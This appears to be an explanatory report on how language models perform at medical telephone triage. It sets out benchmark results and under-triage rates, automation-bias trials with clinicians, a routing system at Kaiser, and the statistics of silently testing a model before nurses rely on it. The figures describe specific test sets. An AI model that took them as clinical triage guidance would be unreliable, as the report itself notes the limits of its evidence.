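Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group and medical school, published the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health in February 2026. They prepared 60 written scenarios from 21 specialties, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then made 16 versions of each scenario by varying details such as the patient's race and insurance and whether somebody played down the symptoms. They collected 960 responses.

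ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Mount Sinai reports that the tool did well in textbook emergencies such as stroke but struggled when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

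The 52% rests on only two diagnoses, so it may not show that the model fails with atypical patients. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) went through the released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* and found that an emergency department was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 scenarios. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of its 64 responses to these four scenarios. Of those 33, 28 concerned asthma and the other five concerned ketoacidosis, so it under-triaged in 88% of the asthma responses and 16% of the ketoacidosis responses. Neither figure shows how often it would miss emergencies in general.

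The right answer for the asthma cases is also open to dispute. The patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and one doctor who reviewed the cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think an immediate hospital visit was the only defensible advice. This doctor disagreed with the three who originally judged the cases.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the same 60 scenarios to six general-purpose models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models gave acceptable answers 81.8% of the time under the original instructions, which required a letter from A to D, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health. The researchers also rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and allowed free-text answers, which made a large difference to the results for the four emergencies.

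| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency answers scored as under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |

The free-text answers were less alarming than their scores. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high. The scale had no level for "today", so this advice counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". The format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, where three models recommended emergency care every time in free text but chose the matching letter in at most 24% of runs.

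About 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model had not been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. A nurse would wait for the patient's reply, but the test ended after the model's first response, so it measured only part of triage.

The models did worse without measurements, which is still worrying for telephone services because callers usually have few to offer. Half the scenarios included measurements or test results, and half gave only symptoms and history. With the original instructions, the six models gave acceptable answers in 86.7% of the cases with measurements and 76.9% of those without. The models also kept under-triaging the asthma patient without measurements, whatever the format, so a service that accepts the original doctors' judgement should expect this error to recur.

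Newer models have since replaced all six. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. The Mount Sinai team plans to evaluate updated versions.

### Newer models and real patients

More recent models did better on average on test questions about breathing and lung problems, but differed considerably from one another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 150 answers from each of three models.

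| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all answers | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Over-triage, all answers | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |

A service can't judge one model by another's results. These figures also come from written questions. There were 50 high-risk answers per model, so the difference between 8% and 16% is only four answers.

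*Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) came closer to a telephone call by having models play a nurse who questions a simulated patient with an eye complaint. A small model recognised 4 of 42 emergencies before its developers trained it on clinical guidance and 29 afterwards. Even after training, it missed 13, and the test used another AI model in place of real patients.

The largest test on real patients took place in a hospital. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared urgency levels assigned by seven models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with those that doctors had given 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models agreed with the doctors in 61.7% of cases. The study treated the doctors' decisions as correct, so some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes. The patients had also come to hospital, so the results are weak evidence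 about callers who could safely stay at home.

Researchers have tested other kinds of AI on recorded emergency calls. Lee and colleagues list a South African model that predicts sepsis, heart attack and cardiac arrest from call transcripts in four languages. Like the Copenhagen model, it screens for a few named conditions. No test of a general-purpose model described here both used recorded calls to a nurse line and followed the callers to see who became seriously ill.

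### Making a model follow the nurses' protocol

A language model can carry out the script rather than replace it. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 apply the Schmitt-Thompson protocols. Their program reads a nurse's intake note, chooses one of 314 adult protocols and answers each of that protocol's questions yes or no. A fixed rule then selects the disposition attached to the most urgent question answered yes.

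They compared this with three simpler methods on 566 invented cases.

| Method | Correct disposition | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 reads the protocol and decides | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 answers the questions, fixed rule decides | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right protocol. On a subset of 50 cases, five nurses chose the correct disposition 94.4% of the time, compared with 98% for the full program. That difference is too small to show that the program was better than the nurses.

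"Correct" here means matching the protocol's recommendation. The protocols' publisher wrote each case to test a particular question in the protocols, and the program's developers are the publisher's software partner. GPT-5.2 scored 47% when it had to choose among many finely graded dispositions without seeing the protocol, and 67% when it only had to choose a broad level of urgency. The 47% therefore does not mean that it gave dangerous advice in half the cases.

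The program did much worse on cases written by other researchers, getting 41% right in one set and 58% in another. Clinical experts thought these cases needed a clarifying question, which the program could not ask. It treats anything missing from the note as a "no". Sam Morrish's nurse ruled out a dangerous rash without asking about all its signs, and the program would do the same whenever a nurse left something out of the note. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can ask questions or pass the case to a nurse.

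Even that version would reproduce the protocol's gaps, and would presumably still recommend home care for the caller with cancer and fleeting chest pain. A service could have an unaided model read the same note and send disagreements to a nurse, but on these cases the two methods would disagree at least 48% of the time (95% minus 47%). It would be more practical to review only the calls in which the protocol recommends home care and the model recommends an emergency department.

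Asking the same model again would be a weak check on its answer. Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 cases ten times each, and in 12 of those cases GPT-5.2 alone chose the wrong level of urgency every time.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

A nurse who reviews a model's advice can prevent harm only if she recognises when the advice is wrong. Experiments on other medical decisions suggest that clinicians often fail to recognise wrong advice.

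*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older model. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half the doctors. These doctors named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who read them may have been larger.

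All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The training did not prevent the problem. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of breast X-rays in which experience partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. The 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which encouraged trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Copenhagen's dispatchers, by contrast, mostly saw false alarms and seldom changed what they did.

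Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatologists and dermatology trainees. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answers and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were initially right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time.

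The cited sources seemed to influence whether doctors kept their own correct answer. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the sources, so doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to think its sources supported it. Still, citations are a poor safeguard if readers can wrongly believe that they support the answer.

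In the same data, the AI's answer was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Doctors with the AI did better than doctors alone, but worse than they would have by always accepting its answer. However, the questions favoured the AI, because the researchers used only those for which it had found enough evidence.

Other studies show a similar pattern, in which doctors using AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first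 opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 studies, quoted in Medical Economics, also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

This is a serious argument against assuming that human review always makes advice safer. It applies less directly to telephone triage, because in these experiments someone had already collected and written down the facts. A nurse has to get the facts from a worried caller, and may hear breathlessness that never reaches the model.

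Clinicians also deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. A service could therefore have nurses record their own disposition before they see the model's. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the skin specialists had answered first and still gave up some correct answers.

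Doctors may also be less easily influenced by a model in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who received this information from the notes of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests the doctors weren't copying its assessments. But the comparison does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

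### A service that already routes patients

Kaiser Permanente, whose advice nurses complained about adherence scores, also uses language models to direct patients in Southern California. The Kaiser Permanente Intelligent Navigator went live in October 2024 on the website where 4.9 million patients can book care. *Intuitive AI portal “drives” patients where they need to go* (Lubell, 2026) describes a process in which the patient first types a request in ordinary language. If it suggests an emergency, such as chest pain, the system connects the patient to a nurse. Otherwise, the patient chooses from options such as a video visit, a telephone appointment or a message to a clinician.

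The nurse discusses the symptoms with the patient before deciding whether to send them to an emergency department, so she can correct a false alarm. Doctors and managers also review how the system performs and adjust it. But Lubell mentions no nurse who checks the remaining requests before patients book. If the system overlooks an emergency, no member of staff can upgrade it at that point.

In a study of about 3 million patient encounters, the Navigator detected 96% of messages with high-risk symptoms, and 97.5% of its warnings were correct. At that rate, it would miss about 40 of every 1,000 patients who described such symptoms. Its share of correct warnings is far higher than the 17.8% for Copenhagen's alerts, but its task is easier. The Navigator has to notice that a patient has described a dangerous symptom, while a Copenhagen alert counts as correct only if the patient really had a cardiac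 arrest. The authors acknowledge that future research should assess what happens to patients.

Accuracy in choosing the type of care was lower, at 81.9% according to Lubell and nearly 88.9% according to Permanente Medicine's *AI-powered patient portal enhances access, safety, and patient satisfaction*. In 2025 the system's lead developer, Khang Nguyen, said in TechTarget's *Kaiser's AI patient portal success hinges on quality checks* that a next step was to use the patient's age, to distinguish a six-month-old from a six-year-old. Lubell reports that the system now uses demographic data. Before such a change, a parent who did not mention a baby's age could have received advice meant for an older child.

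England plans something similar. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reports that an AI tool in the NHS App will direct patients to GPs, pharmacies or emergency departments and reach 200,000 people in its first year.

### What 300 silent calls can show

Before letting nurses rely on a model, a service can run it silently, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model. Suppose the service does this for 300 calls about headache, follows up every caller and finds that the model would have missed no emergency. If the model's true miss rate were 1% of calls, the chance of such a clean result would be

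0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

The result is therefore just compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%. Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n calls without a miss is about 3 divided by n. If the service takes 20,000 headache calls a year, a 1% miss rate would mean about 200 missed emergencies a year.

The upper limit on missed emergencies is much higher as a share of emergencies than as a share of all callers. If only 15 of the 300 callers had an emergency, the model recognised all 15, but it could still miss up to 18% of emergencies in a larger group of callers.

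This may be enough to justify some reliance on the model. Suppose it gave 240 of the 300 callers a less urgent disposition. The upper limit for missed emergencies among them is 3/240, or 1.25%, which is below the 4.8% break-even threshold from the earlier examples. A nurse can therefore reasonably accept the model's less urgent advice for an ordinary headache. But if she notices something the model has not taken into account that multiplies the odds of an emergency by five, the risk could be as high as 6%, and she should be free to upgrade the call.

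Rare conditions need a different test, because 300 calls may not include any.

| Share of headache calls with the condition | Chance that 300 calls include none | Calls needed for about 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 300,000 |

Thirty cases of a condition without a miss would show only that the model probably misses fewer than 10% of patients with it. Collecting 30 cases from new calls could take years. It would be quicker to search hospital records for 30 past callers who turned out to have, for example, bleeding around the brain, and run the model on their recorded calls. The service would still need ordinary calls to count false alarms. The recordings contain answers only to the questions the nurse asked, so they can't show whether the model would have asked better ones.

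For conditions too rare even for this, a service can write difficult test cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) included atypical cases with misleading cues in its test of six models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. But written cases can cover only the gaps that somebody has thought of.

The headache calls do not show how well the model handles abdominal pain. Testing 300 calls for each of the 314 adult Schmitt-Thompson protocols would take 94,200 calls, so a service would probably have to start with its most common complaints and keep nurses on the usual protocols for the rest. Staff can easily forget this limit when a model gives advice on any complaint, so the software should withhold the model's advice on complaints the service has not tested.

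An update creates a similar problem, because the 300 calls tested the old version. Changing the instructions can also make the advice better or worse. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant's share of acceptable answers in the patient-style cases rose from 74.2% to 90.0%.

If the service has kept the 300 recordings and their outcomes, it can run the new version on them before nurses see its advice. If no disposition changes, the update probably changes fewer than 1% of headache dispositions. If some change, reviewers can concentrate on those. Without the recordings, a service that takes 100 headache calls a month and updates the model monthly could never get the upper limit for the version in use below about 3%. The service should also add new calls regularly and withhold all the recordings from the developer, who might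 otherwise tune the model to pass the test.
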